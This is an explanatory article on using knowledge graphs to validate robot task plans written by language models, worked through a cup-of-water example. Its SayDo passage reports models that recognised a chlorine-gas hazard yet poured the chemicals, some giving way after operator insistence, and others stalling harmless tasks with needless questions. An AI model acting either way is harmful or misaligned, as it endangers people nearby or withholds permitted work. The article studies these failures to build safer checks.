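# Using knowledge graphs to check robot plans written by language models before execution

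## Why a robot plan written by a language model needs a check

A household or service robot usually runs on two layers of software. The lower layer carries out basic actions, such as driving to a room or gripping a cup, and the upper layer chooses and orders them. Since about 2022, researchers have been using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for the upper layer because they can turn a request in ordinary speech into a list of steps. The steps tend to read well, but they may not fit the room the robot is in. One remedy is to check them against a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts about the robot's surroundings, before the robot moves.

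### From a request to a task plan

The action set consists of the actions the lower layer can carry out. A task plan is an ordered list of these actions, meant to fulfil a request. For example, a plan might be goto(kitchen) followed by pick_up(cup_1, shelf_1). The planner is the language model that writes the plan, together with its prompt, which is the text a programmer puts before the request.

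*Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) describes how a language model's text becomes a robot plan. The prompt contains the request and any facts the system has looked up about the objects involved. The model answers in text, and a parser splits the answer into lines. Other software then replaces each line with the action from the robot's set that is closest in meaning, based on a numerical representation of each. Every step in the resulting plan is therefore something the robot can attempt, but the attempt may still fail.

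They attribute the failures to the way a language model produces plausible sequences from statistical correlations, without rigorous inference from one step to the next. Cups are often on shelves and water often comes from jugs, so a plan that includes a shelf and a jug looks fine, and it would work in many kitchens.

The rules that would catch a bad step often exist only in the prompt. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a rule-based filter for task plans, gives the example that a robot must find an object before picking it up. Nothing enforces that rule until the simulator returns an error, and most systems then retry until something works, which hides how brittle the plan was. *HEAL* (2025) deliberately creates mismatches between the request and the room by adding nonexistent objects to the request, removing objects the task needs, replacing object names with synonyms, or making the scene contradict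 the task.

### A cup of water

Suppose someone asks a robot: "Warm a cup of water and bring it to the living room." The facts are these:

- cup_1 is on kitchen_table, and spoon_1, which is metal, is in cup_1
- sink_1 is in the kitchen
- microwave_1 is closed and off
- the kitchen joins the living room by a corridor (6 m, wet floor) or by the hall (10 m, dry)
- the robot starts in the hall

The planner returns this task plan:

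1. goto(kitchen)
2. pick_up(cup_1, shelf_1)
3. fill(cup_1, jug_1)
4. put_in(cup_1, microwave_1)
5. toggle_on(microwave_1)
6. pick_up(cup_1, microwave_1)
7. goto(living_room)

Step 2 has the wrong location, since the cup is on the table. Step 3 needs a jug, but there is no jug among the facts, so the water would have to come from the sink. Step 4 puts the cup into a microwave whose door is closed, because no earlier step opens it. Step 5 would heat the metal spoon, which is still in the cup. Step 7 gives a destination but no route. If the navigation software takes the shortest way, the robot will carry a cup of warm water down the wet corridor.

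A careful reader who saw only the plan might suspect a problem with the door, since people normally keep microwaves shut. The plan doesn't mention the spoon or the wet floor. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that many risks depend on where objects are, whether people are present and how the workspace is laid out, so nobody can sort safe plans from unsafe ones by their wording alone.

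### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | a store of facts in which things are nodes and the relations between them are labelled links | nodes for cup_1 and kitchen_table, with a link labelled "on" |
| Triple | one fact in the graph: thing, relation, thing | (cup_1, on, kitchen_table) |
| Ontology | the general part of the graph: classes, their properties and the relations allowed between them | Spoon is a subclass of Utensil |
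| Scene graph | a graph of the particular objects and places the robot has perceived or been given, with their spatial relations | (spoon_1, in, cup_1) |
| Precondition | what must be true before an action | put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) needs an open door |
| Effect | what the action changes | afterwards, (cup_1, in, microwave_1) |
| Validator | the component that accepts or rejects a task plan before execution | it rejects step 2, because cup_1 is not on shelf_1 |

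The same pattern can hold a property, as in (microwave_1, state, closed). Some designs extend it, such as the one in *Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs* (Qi, Kyebambo and colleagues, 2024), which uses facts with a fourth part for attributes. Grounding matches a general word or rule to particular things in the graph, so that "a cup" in the request becomes cup_1.

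Preconditions and effects let a validator follow a plan over time. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of cooking plans, defines the action "grab" with two preconditions, that the robot's hands are empty and that the object is one it can grip, and one effect, that the robot now holds the object. For each action in turn, the benchmark's executor tests the preconditions against the current facts, then applies the effects to update those facts. If a plan has two "grab" actions in a row, the second fails because the robot's hands are no longer empty, although either would have passed alone.

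A validator can let an unsafe plan through, which is a false acceptance, or block a safe one, which is a false rejection.

### Infeasible plans and unsafe plans

The faults in the kitchen are of two kinds, and confusing them causes trouble. The shelf, jug and door faults stop the robot, while the spoon and corridor faults let it carry on and do harm.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between a feasible plan and a safe one. An action *a* takes the state *s* to a new state *M(s, a)* if *s* satisfies the preconditions of *a*; otherwise the result is undefined. A plan is feasible if each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the earlier actions and the final state meets the goal. To define safety, the paper adds a counter *d*, which starts at zero. Some actions have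 a danger condition, and running one while its condition holds raises *d*. A plan is safe if it is feasible and *d* is still zero at the end.

Their example is the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Putting the knife on the table raises *d* if a child is near the table and does not change it otherwise. The robot can also put down the knife by opening a drawer, placing the knife inside and closing it, which leaves *d* at zero. Similarly, step 5 in the kitchen example, toggle_on(microwave_1), raises *d* if there is metal inside the microwave, including metal inside a cup.

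By this definition the plan for warming water is only infeasible, because it fails at step 2, before the robot reaches the microwave. If the problems with the shelf, the jug and the door were corrected and nothing else changed, the robot could carry out the plan and would microwave a spoon. A validator that tests only feasibility, and sends the plan back for repair until it passes, would therefore have made this robot more dangerous.

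Zhang and colleagues' measurements show the same pattern. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-source model, with and without a mode in which it reasons in text before answering. With that mode on, the share of feasible plans rose from 51.4% to 99.3%, and the share of safe plans rose from 19.0% to 56.3%. The difference between the two, which is the share of plans that were feasible but unsafe, also rose, from 32.4% to 43.0%.

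Some validators report whether a plan has an unmet precondition or breaks a safety constraint. The one in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) also returns separate results for a malformed plan and for one that runs but misses its goal. Not every error fits neatly into either the precondition or the safety category, though. Lu and colleagues use "latent failure" for any error that breaks no precondition and only shows up later. Cutting vegetables on a board that has just held raw chicken is a latent failure, and so is making a cake without baking powder, but only the first is unsafe.

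### How often unchecked plans go wrong

*SIMMER* reports the starkest figures for infeasible plans. On 100 cooking tasks, 74 of GPT-5.4's plans contained at least one action that could not run, as did 66 of Gemini 3 Flash's and 85 of Claude Opus 4.6's. The tasks are long, averaging about 27 actions, and a single error makes a plan infeasible. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.75 such errors per plan. Most errors came from failing to track the state of the robot's body, such as reaching for an egg while already holding a bowl. A small share involved invented objects, like the jug. The prompt also matters a lot, since GPT-5.4's faulty plans fell from 74 to 38 when Lu and colleagues told it to predict the state change before each action.

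Even models that rarely write infeasible plans often write unsafe ones. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave nine models complete written descriptions of household scenes, asked for whole plans and ran them in a text simulator. One of the hazards was a metal spoon in a microwave. With the basic prompt, Gemini-3-pro reached the goal in 93.4% of 243 tasks, but did so without triggering any hazard in only 35.8%.

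That second figure is low partly because the scoring is strict. Each scene holds about twelve potential hazards, and a plan fails if it leaves a cupboard door open at the end, just as it would if it started a fire. By this standard the plan for warming water has a sixth fault, because it never turns the microwave off. Gemini-3-pro scored 78.2% after Farag and colleagues added examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a round of self-review to the prompt.

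Zhang and colleagues got a milder result from a similar test. Their best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a feasible plan on 0.4% of tasks and produced a dangerous one on about 28%. They chose these 1,044 tasks because they were difficult for a panel of seven models, so the rate on everyday tasks is presumably lower. Perhaps more telling, feasibility across 18 open-source models ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size, while the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they could run, stayed between 38% and 57%.

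Most of these models have since had successors, some of which do much better. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven tasks where the request is harmless but the scene is hazardous, as when two bottles that the robot is to mix turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. In one setting, where the model writes its whole plan before anything runs, Alt's counts add up to 210 unsafe plans out of 660, roughly a third. These include cases where the model first declined and then gave way when the operator insisted. Most of the unsafe plans came from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 11% to 31%.

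This is a single-author preprint with few tasks, and the only safe response in each hazardous scene is to decline, which is seldom the case in real rooms. Still, it is the best evidence so far that a newer model may need the check less. The improvement has a drawback, because even when there was no hazard, the two GPT models left 19% and 24% of the tasks unfinished in the settings that ask for a single answer, mostly because they stopped to ask about harmless liquids. A system that could look up what a beaker holds would have less reason to stop.

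*SayDo* also reports that the model had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes, which counts against lack of information as the cause. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that the mixture would release chlorine gas, poured it, and mentioned the gas in its report afterwards. Alt suggests a safeguard on the robot's calls, such as a monitor that compares each pour or placement with the records.

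If a robot starts without a check and deals with errors as they come, it can miss failures that don't block an action. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this approach by giving GPT-5.4 the updated state after every step. Errors that block an action fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Unlike a blocked action, a contaminated cutting board produces no error message, and each extra action added during replanning is another chance to contaminate something. Some of the damage is also beyond repair by the time anyone could notice it. Of GPT-5.4's 100 original plans, 24 contained a failure that no later action could undo.

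### Three uses of a graph

Papers that combine a language model with a knowledge graph may use the graph in quite different ways. The graph may supply facts to the planner or to a language model that judges the finished plan, or a program may query the graph and judge the plan.

A knowledge graph can be used to inform the planner before any plan is checked. Petruzzellis and colleagues extract the part of the graph that concerns the objects in the task, with their types, properties and current state, and put it in the prompt. In the kitchen example, this would probably fix the errors with the shelf and the jug, since the prompt would now include the cup's location on the table and list a sink. It would help less with the spoon error. *CAPSafe* in effect tested this approach, because it gave every model the full state of the scene, and even the best model still triggered hazards in most tasks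 under the basic prompt. Putting the graph in the prompt makes a good plan more likely but provides no way to reject a bad one.

When a language model acts as the judge, it receives a proposed action or plan along with facts from the graph, and answers safe or unsafe. Farag and colleagues also tested this on single actions, and Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, classified 92.6% of them correctly. But when the same model wrote plans with the basic prompt, only 15.6% were both successful and safe. Its ability to recognise a hazard apparently did not extend to avoiding hazards across a long plan. This is a decent argument for making judgment a separate step, whether a person, a language model or another system does it.

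When a program checks a plan, the result depends on the facts and the rules, not on how the plan is worded. *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) treats each action as an edit to the scene graph. A plate can be moved only if it exists as a node and has no links to objects resting on it. If the test passes, the program deletes the link between the plate and its old support, adds a link to the new one, and tests the next action against the changed graph. The planner already had the list of constraints, but *VeriGraph* adds the checking loop because the language model tended to lose track of them on difficult tasks.

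Real systems combine these uses. Petruzzellis and colleagues give the planner information from the graph, then run a separate symbolic validator on the plan it writes. Qi and colleagues have the language model turn its own plan into database queries, which are run against the graph. The lookup is mechanical, but a language model chooses what to look up, so the check will miss the spoon in the cup if the model writes no query about the cup's contents.

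### From robot knowledge bases to SayPlan

Robots used knowledge bases long before language models wrote plans for them. KnowRob, which Moritz Tenorth and Michael Beetz introduced in 2009, combined an ontology of household objects and actions with what the robot perceived, and the robot's control programs could query the result. RoboBrain, which Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues presented in 2014, gathered knowledge from the internet, simulation and robots' own trials into one large graph for many robots to share. Both systems helped robots act, but neither had to check plans written by a language model, which can include a step merely because it sounds right.

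The need for a check arose with SayCan, a Google system from 2022. It weighed a language model's proposals against learned estimates of whether each skill would succeed in the current situation, which kept the robot to things it could physically do. Ekpo and colleagues object that this approach takes a great deal of training data. The estimates also mainly cover feasibility. An estimate that the robot can lift a cup into the microwave doesn't show whether it is safe to leave a metal spoon in the cup.

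SayPlan, from 2023, combined the two lines of work. As Ekpo and colleagues describe it, the system starts from an existing three-dimensional scene graph of a building with several rooms, uses a language model to work on that graph, and verifies the plans with a graph simulator. *VeriGraph* instead has a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, build the graph from a photograph of the scene, so the validator's facts come from a model that can itself make mistakes.

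## Deciding what the graph must contain

Any check will use only a small fraction of the facts about a kitchen. A practical way to choose which facts to include is to go through the robot's possible actions, list what could make each one fail or do harm, and put only those facts in the graph.

### Working back from the actions

For the cup of water, the list looks like this:

- goto(place): whether the place exists, which ways lead there, how long each way is, what state its floor is in and whether anything blocks it
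- pick_up(thing, support): where the thing is, whether the robot can grip it and whether the robot's hand is empty
- fill(container, source): whether the source supplies water, whether the container holds liquid and what is already in it
- put_in(thing, container): whether the robot is holding the thing and whether the container's door is open
- toggle_on(appliance): whether the door is shut, what is inside, including things inside other things, and what material each of them is

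Opening, closing, and switching off the microwave depend on the same door and power states, so these actions add almost nothing to the list.

The list can be as short as the one in *SAGE*, whose filter tracks five fields (arrived, found, holding, opened and on), the minimum for the preconditions in its action set. Each new type of action needs its own fields. These five would catch the closed microwave door but miss the spoon, because none of them records what a cup contains or which objects are metal. The list therefore needs to cover the conditions that make each action dangerous as well as its preconditions.

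Qi and colleagues put much more in their graph. Besides objects and places, it has nodes for tasks, obstacles and sensor readings, and it stores gripping forces, object orientations and ranges for the arm's joints. They need this extra detail because they use the graph to control the arm as well as to check plans. A validator for task plans can omit most of it, since a step like pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table) contains no joint angle to compare with the graph.

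A schema sets out the types of node, relation and attribute that a graph may contain. This one would cover the kitchen example:

| Node type | Relations | Attributes | Check it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | at a Place; holds an Object | none | goto starts from the right place; pick_up finds an empty hand |
| Place (kitchen, hall, corridor) | joins another Place | length, floor, passage | goto has a usable route |
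| Surface (kitchen_table) | in a Place | none | pick_up names the right support |
| Object (cup_1, spoon_1) | on a Surface; in an Object or Appliance | material, grippable, holds liquid, contents inspected | pick_up and fill can run; toggle_on heats no metal |
| Appliance (microwave_1) | in a Place | door, power | put_in finds an open door; toggle_on finds a shut one |
| Water source (sink_1) | in a Place | working | fill has a real source |

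The corridor is a node here, although a link between the kitchen and the living room might seem more natural. In most graph databases a link can't point at another link, so if the corridor were a link, a chair standing in it couldn't be linked to it.

The schema also lets the graph record that the spoon is in the cup. When the robot lifts the cup, the validator changes only the cup's own links, and the spoon's location changes with them because the spoon is still linked to the cup. If the graph listed the spoon as on kitchen_table instead, it would still list it there after the cup went into the microwave, and the check for metal would wrongly pass.

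### Property graph, ontology or web standards

Different kinds of database can hold the same schema. Qi and colleagues use Neo4j, a database for property graphs, in which both nodes and links can have attributes. This suits their four-part facts, whose fourth part holds details such as a sensor reading or an operating state. For example, a link between two places can store its length, and a link between a cup and a table can store the time when a camera saw the cup there.

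Neo4j checks little beyond simple constraints, such as a unique name for each node. All other checks depend on the queries, and a faulty query may produce no error message. The route query that Qi and colleagues print follows CONNECTS_TO links from the start to the destination and is meant to discard any path that includes a HAS_OBSTACLE link. As printed, it can never discard a path, because it follows only CONNECTS_TO links. Elsewhere they describe a detected obstacle as an extra node, which this query wouldn't visit either. The code on their robots may differ from the listing. A written schema helps to prevent this kind of mistake because it specifies in one place whether an obstacle is a node, a link or an attribute.

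An ontology adds general knowledge about classes. Petruzzellis and colleagues use OntoThor, a kitchen ontology that Cornelio and Diab built for AI2-THOR, a simulated home. It places Apple under Sliceable, for instance, so apple-1 counts as sliceable once the robot's software labels it an apple. The knowledge graph begins as a copy of the ontology. As the robot works, the system adds particular objects, a record of each action, and triples derived from the camera and labelled sounds. The graph holds both lasting properties, such as whether an appliance has a switch, and states that change, such as open or cooked.

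OntoThor can supply the facts that microwaves open and that a particular one is closed, but it doesn't determine whether the put_in action may go ahead. A Python program tests preconditions and effects, which Petruzzellis and colleagues wrote separately by hand in a form based on PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

The third option is a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. RDF writes facts as triples, OWL adds logical statements about classes and relations, and SHACL tests whether the data has a required form. If an OWL ontology declares the relation "in" to be transitive, and the graph has spoon_1 in cup_1 and cup_1 in microwave_1, a reasoner adds the fact that spoon_1 is in microwave_1. In Neo4j, whoever writes the query has to remember to follow the chain. SHACL can flag a microwave with no door state, or one whose door state is "warm". A plain triple cannot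 attach a length or a time to a relation, so these need extra nodes or an extension of the standard.

*From Detection to Action* (2026), an industrial example of this family, deals with faults in process plants. Its graph describes each process as a state machine, with the states, the transitions between them, the conditions that permit each transition and the relevant operating limits. A language model queries the graph in SPARQL, the query language for RDF, and proposes a path from the faulty state back to a normal one. Another query finds the hardware involved and the commands it accepts. Safety validation is a separate step. A microwave could be modelled the same way, with "running" reachable only from a state in which the door is shut.

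None of these stores tracks how the state changes with each step of a plan, so the validator must do this. For one robot in one flat, a property graph is probably the easiest to start with. OWL and SHACL become more attractive as the number of object types grows and several people maintain the graph, because they allow more of the rules to be stored with the data instead of in individual queries.

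### What a missing fact means

Suppose the graph has no record of an obstacle in the corridor. A camera may have shown the corridor empty a minute ago, or the robot may never have looked. The robot should treat these cases differently, but the graph is the same in both.

There are two standard ways to interpret a fact's absence from the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, the fact is false, so an obstacle that isn't recorded is taken not to exist. Under the open-world assumption, the fact may be true or false. Database queries generally use the closed-world assumption, as does classical PDDL planning. OWL uses the open-world assumption, which suits the web because no source there has complete information.

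With a closed-world reading, the danger of a missing fact depends on whether the condition requires something to be present or absent. The action pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table) requires the cup to be on the table. If that fact is missing, the validator rejects the step, and the worst outcome is a false rejection. The safety condition on toggle_on requires that there be no metal in the microwave, so if nobody has recorded the spoon, the validator accepts the step and the microwave starts. Many safety conditions also require an absence, such as "no obstacle" and "no child nearby". Even a corrected version of the route query would return an unexplored corridor as a SafePath, Qi and colleagues' name for the query's result.

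A purely open-world reading is no better for this purpose. It can never establish that the kitchen has no jug, because the graph may be missing a fact. It also doesn't expose gaps in the data. If an OWL ontology requires every corridor to have exactly one floor state, and the graph gives none for a particular corridor, the reasoner reports no error. It infers that the corridor has a floor state that nobody has recorded.

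A workable graph mixes the two readings. Its designer can declare some parts complete, so that once somebody has inventoried the kitchen's containers, a jug that isn't in the graph is assumed not to exist. For safety conditions, the graph should store the answer explicitly. In the schema above, the attribute "passage" can be clear, blocked or unknown. It starts as unknown and changes to clear only after a camera has covered the whole corridor. The validator requires "clear", so a plan can't pass merely because the graph records no obstacle. "Contents inspected" does the same for the cup, since its list of contents may be empty only because nobody has looked inside.

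SHACL is useful here because it tests the data as it stands. A rule can require every place to have exactly one of the three passage values, so a missing entry shows up as a fault in the graph before any plan depends on it.

Some camera-based systems already store part of what this requires. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that builds a record called SceneMemory from colour and depth images of a tabletop. The record holds "object hypotheses" with labels, approximate positions and visibility states, and the planner works only from a summary of it. "Hypotheses" is the right word because a detection can be wrong. The visibility state lets the system distinguish a hidden object from a visible one. The graph also needs to record how much of each place the camera has covered, and when.

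Allowing the value "unknown" makes the system reject more plans. A robot that had never looked into any cups could not heat anything, so the system also needs a way to send the robot to look inside them.

### One name for each thing

Even a complete graph is of little use if the plan and the graph use different words. A person may ask for the cup on the table, the planner may write "tabletop", and the graph may contain "kitchen_table". Qi and colleagues' location query matches only an object named exactly "cup" at a location named exactly "kitchen_table", so a plan that used "tabletop" would fail even with the cup in the right place. Conversely, a check that treats all flat surfaces as the same could pass a plan that sends the robot to the countertop instead of the table.

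A naming dictionary lists the words people may use for each thing in the graph. The entry for kitchen_table might include "table", "tabletop" and "dining table", and the entry for countertop might include "counter" and "worktop". If a word appears in two entries, the system has to ask which thing the person means. Somebody must write the dictionary. Its failures are easy to notice, though, because an unlisted word matches nothing.

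Petruzzellis and colleagues match object names by similarity instead, as they do with actions, and pick the closest available object. This handles words that nobody thought to list, but it always finds a match, even for an object that doesn't exist. The invented jug in the cup-of-water plan would be matched to something the kitchen does have, perhaps the sink or another cup, and the validator would not detect the error. Requiring a minimum similarity score for a match would reduce this risk.

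*ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for mobile robots that handle objects, avoids much of this matching. Its software copies object identifiers and positions from the robot's memory into the planner's prompt instead of inferring them from a free-form description of the scene. If the planner then writes cup_1, the validator only has to compare identifiers, and the system needs the dictionary only for the person's original words.

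Identifiers have to be specific as well as consistent. "Screw" is too vague when a kit contains screws of two lengths, as is "cup" when one of two cups has a spoon in it. *CAPER* (2026), which turns assembly manuals into robot plans, links each step to the exact part for that product and checks the assignments against the inventory. Petruzzellis and colleagues give the planner class names, such as Apple, when it outlines the task, and names for individual objects, such as apple-1, when it writes the detailed steps.

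An object's name can also stop being valid partway through a plan. In one example plan, the robot cracks Egg-1, and later steps call it EggCracked-1. The schema therefore has to specify which actions create or remove nodes, or the validator will reject the cracked egg as an invented object.

### Where the facts come from

The simplest way to fill the graph is for a person to type in the facts. This works well for facts that rarely change and are hard to determine from camera images, such as whether a cup is microwave-safe.

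Building plans can supply rooms, doors and distances, including the 6 m corridor and the 10 m hall, but they describe what an architect intended. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) notes that methods that take an assembly robot's task descriptions from design files, manuals or ontologies assume that the design matches the physical state of the parts. A floor plan has the same weakness, since it can't show a wet floor or a door that somebody has since bricked up.

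Cameras supply the facts that change. Qi and colleagues' robot stores the objects it detects and their relative positions, and updates the graph from the logs of finished tasks. Facts from cameras also introduce errors, which need separate treatment.

Equipment manuals cover what neither a camera nor a floor plan can show, such as which button starts the microwave, but they are hard for software to read. *CheckManual* (2025), a benchmark on operating appliances from their manuals, collected 110 real manuals covering 11 types of appliance. These manuals usually identify parts by lines drawn from a picture to names or numbers. Instructions may be plain text, such as "Rotate temperature knob 90° clockwise", close-up drawings of a door open and shut, or diagrams of a part in motion. Software that extracts only the text would miss some of the facts.

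*Robot Operating Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* presents ApBot, a system that uses a vision-language model to turn an appliance's manual into a structured, symbolic model of the appliance. ApBot then matches the actions in the symbolic model to the controls on the real panel, and corrects the model from what the camera shows as the robot operates the appliance. For microwave_1, such a model might contain the states "idle" and "running", the action "start", the condition that the door must be shut, and the position of the start button. The states, action and condition would go into the validator's graph, and the button's position would go to the software that moves the arm.

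On a range of simulated and real appliances, ApBot completed significantly more tasks than large vision-language models that controlled the appliance directly. This is good evidence that a structured model helps a robot use an appliance, but weaker evidence that it helps check safety, because the robot can complete every task with a model that leaves out the warning about metal.

*Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026) criticises both ApBot and *CheckManual* for chaining separate modules, which makes them slow and lets errors build up. Slowness is less of a problem for a validator's graph, because the system can read the manual once, when somebody installs the microwave. But errors are more serious, since a wrong fact stays in the graph and affects every later plan. A person should probably review the extracted facts, which is still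 less work than typing them all in.

A designer can use the list of hazards in ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, to decide which attributes the schema should have. Safety standards supply few facts about a particular kitchen, so a person or an automated system still has to fill in the values.

### Recording when and how

Because the facts come from so many sources, each needs a note of its source and time. The time matters because a cup may move within a minute, even though the walls will be in the same place next year. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), which describes language-model systems for factories, ties each memory entry to an equipment identifier, a time and the operating conditions. An old fault record is useful only with details of how the machine was set up and running when the fault occurred. In the kitchen, the entry for the microwave door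 might read "closed, camera, 10:42".

The source also matters when people or programs can change the graph. In Qi and colleagues' design, a person can override a rejected action, and the system then changes the graph to reflect the decision. Unless the graph labels that change as an override, it looks like an observation, and the next plan will rely on it. The planner should not have permission to write to the graph, because it could then add a fact, such as (jug_1, in, kitchen), that supports its own plan. *ADM-Planner* prevents its language model from editing memory directly.

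### How much to build by hand

Graphs built by hand are reliable but narrow in scope. OntoThor covers one type of simulated kitchen, whose list of objects is short enough to fit in a prompt. Petruzzellis and colleagues could write the conditions for basic actions by hand because the action set is finite, but those conditions are specific to the simulator.

They judged it impractical to do the same for broader steps, such as "Pour wine into the cup", because there is no fixed list of them, so they had a language model write the conditions instead. With Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, 47% of the broad steps in their full system passed formal verification at first, and 74% passed after correction. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger model from the same year, all of them passed at the first attempt. Passing means that the conditions are consistent from step to step, but they can still be wrong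 about the kitchen.

Factories are a better setting for hand-built knowledge because a production line handles a known set of parts, whereas anyone can bring a new object into a kitchen. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025), a survey, reports that planning methods based on stored knowledge and skills perform excellently in industry, where expert systems did similar work before knowledge graphs existed.

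For a home, it is reasonable to write the classes, actions and harm conditions by hand and get the particulars from cameras and manuals. Giving each class default values can greatly reduce the data entry. A kitchen with 200 objects and five attributes each would need 1,000 values if they were entered object by object, but only 200 if the objects fall into 40 classes with defaults.

Defaults bring back the problem of missing facts, because a default is a guess about an object that nobody has examined. For attributes that affect safety, the default should be "unknown" or the more dangerous value. If the class Spoon has the default material "metal", the validator will wrongly reject plans to microwave a wooden spoon until somebody corrects that spoon's entry. This is safer than a default of "wood", which would let the validator approve a plan to microwave a steel spoon.

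## Checking objects, locations and preconditions step by step

A validator can run a task plan on a copy of the graph before the robot carries out the plan in the room. Published validators mostly follow the same routine, but they differ in how much of the room's state they track and where they get the goal.

### The routine

1. Parse the plan into actions, each with a name and arguments.
2. Match the action's name to the action set, and check the number and type of its arguments.
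3. Ground each argument by finding its node in the graph.
4. Test the action's preconditions against the working copy of the graph.
5. If they hold, apply the action's effects to the copy.
6. Go to the next action and repeat from the second item.
7. After the last action, compare the copy with the goal.

An invented action such as teleport(kitchen) fails the second check. The jug fails the third because it has no node in the graph, and the cup on the wrong shelf fails the fourth. Keeping these failures separate helps because each needs a different error message.

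Programs that check plans step by step are older than language models. VAL, from 2004, is a widely used checker for plans written in PDDL. *LOGIV* (2026), a system for long robot tasks, uses VAL to check each action's arguments, preconditions and effects, as well as the final goal. If a check fails, VAL reports where and why.

A validator can also be very small. The filter in *SAGE* is about 250 lines of Python. Its rules require the robot to find an object before picking it up, to have an empty hand when picking it up, and to put things only into an open container. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds, so the filter can check every plan and recheck it after each change.

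Placing the filter between a planner and the simulated home AI2-THOR raised the share of steps that the simulator carried out by up to 0.11, with the largest gain for a planner that had no check of its own. Some of the gain may come from how the share is calculated, since steps that the filter blocks never reach the simulator and so can't fail there.

The filter's five fields start out empty, though, and none of them records where an object is. It would accept pick_up(cup_1, shelf_1) as long as an earlier step had found the cup. It checks the order of the steps, and a graph adds the facts about the room.

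Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, do start from a graph, and they sort preconditions into four kinds:

- proximity: the robot is near the thing it is about to handle
- affordance: the thing allows the action, as a microwave allows opening
- gripper state: the hand is empty, or holds the right object
- accessibility: every container around the thing is open

This is a decent checklist for writing action definitions. The grasp action also takes only the object as its argument, and the graph supplies the location, so the planner cannot name the wrong shelf. But a wrong shelf can be a useful warning that the planner is wrong about the room, and this design removes that warning.

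### Comparing the end state with the goal

The last item in the routine checks the end state. It is separate from the others because a plan can pass that check and still contain a step the robot can't carry out. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), which trains planners by reinforcement learning, gives the example of a plan to put a candle in a basket. If the plan never opens the basket, the end state may still look partly right, but the robot could not have put the candle inside. A plan can also run from start to finish and miss its goal. If somebody deletes the fill action from an otherwise sound plan for warming water, every remaining action can run, but the robot delivers an empty cup.

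To make the comparison, the system needs a goal in the same form as the graph, which a person or program has to extract from the request. For the cup of water, the goal might be that the robot is in the living room holding cup_1, and that cup_1 contains warm water. Wang and colleagues produce such goals with a small language model trained on 8,000 synthetic examples. Each goal is a partial graph that lists only what must be true at the end. Ekpo and colleagues use a vision-language model to produce a complete goal graph from a picture or an instruction, and a plan succeeds only if its final graph matches it.

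A complete goal graph is stricter because it also catches anything the robot has left in the wrong place, but it must specify the goal state of every object in the scene. In both designs, a language model writes the goal, and the validator cannot detect mistakes in it. For example, if the extracted goal leaves out "warm", a plan that never uses the microwave will pass.

### The kitchen plan, action by action

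Suppose the robot has one hand and must be in the same room as whatever it handles. It needs an empty hand to open or close a door, and the microwave opens only when it is off. Suppose also that the graph lists shelf_1, an empty shelf in the kitchen.

This is what the validator finds if it carries on after each failure and leaves the copy unchanged by any action that fails:

| Action | Facts needed | Verdict | Graph change |
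|---|---|---|---|
| 1. goto(kitchen) | kitchen exists; the hall leads to it | pass | robot is in the kitchen |
| 2. pick_up(cup_1, shelf_1) | cup_1 is on shelf_1; cup_1 is grippable; hand is empty | fail: cup_1 is on kitchen_table | none |
| 3. fill(cup_1, jug_1) | jug_1 exists and supplies water; robot holds cup_1 | fail: no node for jug_1; hand is empty | none |
| 4. put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) | robot holds cup_1; door is open | fail: hand is empty; door is closed | none |
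| 5. toggle_on(microwave_1) | door is closed; power is off | pass | power is on |
| 6. pick_up(cup_1, microwave_1) | cup_1 is in microwave_1; door is open; hand is empty | fail: cup_1 is on kitchen_table; door is closed | none |
| 7. goto(living_room) | living_room exists; a way leads there | pass | robot is in the living room |
| End state | robot in living_room with cup_1, which contains warm water | fail: cup_1 is still on kitchen_table | |

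Four of the seven actions fail, but some of the reasons are only consequences of the failure at step 2. The robot never picked up the cup, so its hand is empty at steps 3 and 4, and the cup isn't in the microwave at step 6. Step 5 is a worse problem because it passes while the microwave is empty in the working copy. That result doesn't show what will happen once the earlier steps are corrected and the microwave contains a cup with a spoon in it.

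For this reason, any verdict after the first failure is provisional. *SAGE* stops at the first failure and reports only that one. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* logs the error and continues, which makes sense in training because it gives the planner as much feedback as possible. A validator on a robot could also continue, as long as it marks the later verdicts as provisional and checks the whole plan again after each correction.

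Correcting this plan requires replacing the shelf with kitchen_table and the jug with sink_1, and opening the microwave while the robot's only hand is free. Inserting open(microwave_1) just before step 4 would address the named fault but still fail, because the robot is holding the cup by then. Petruzzellis and colleagues have a reference plan for nearly the same request, also with a one-armed robot, in which the robot leaves the cup in the sink, opens the microwave and goes back for the cup. A shorter solution is to open the door before picking up the cup.

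Whether an open action needs an empty hand depends on the robot, and rule sets differ on this. The rule in *SAGE* requires only that the robot has found the appliance. Under it, the validator would pass the obvious correction, but a real one-handed robot would get stuck because its hand is full.

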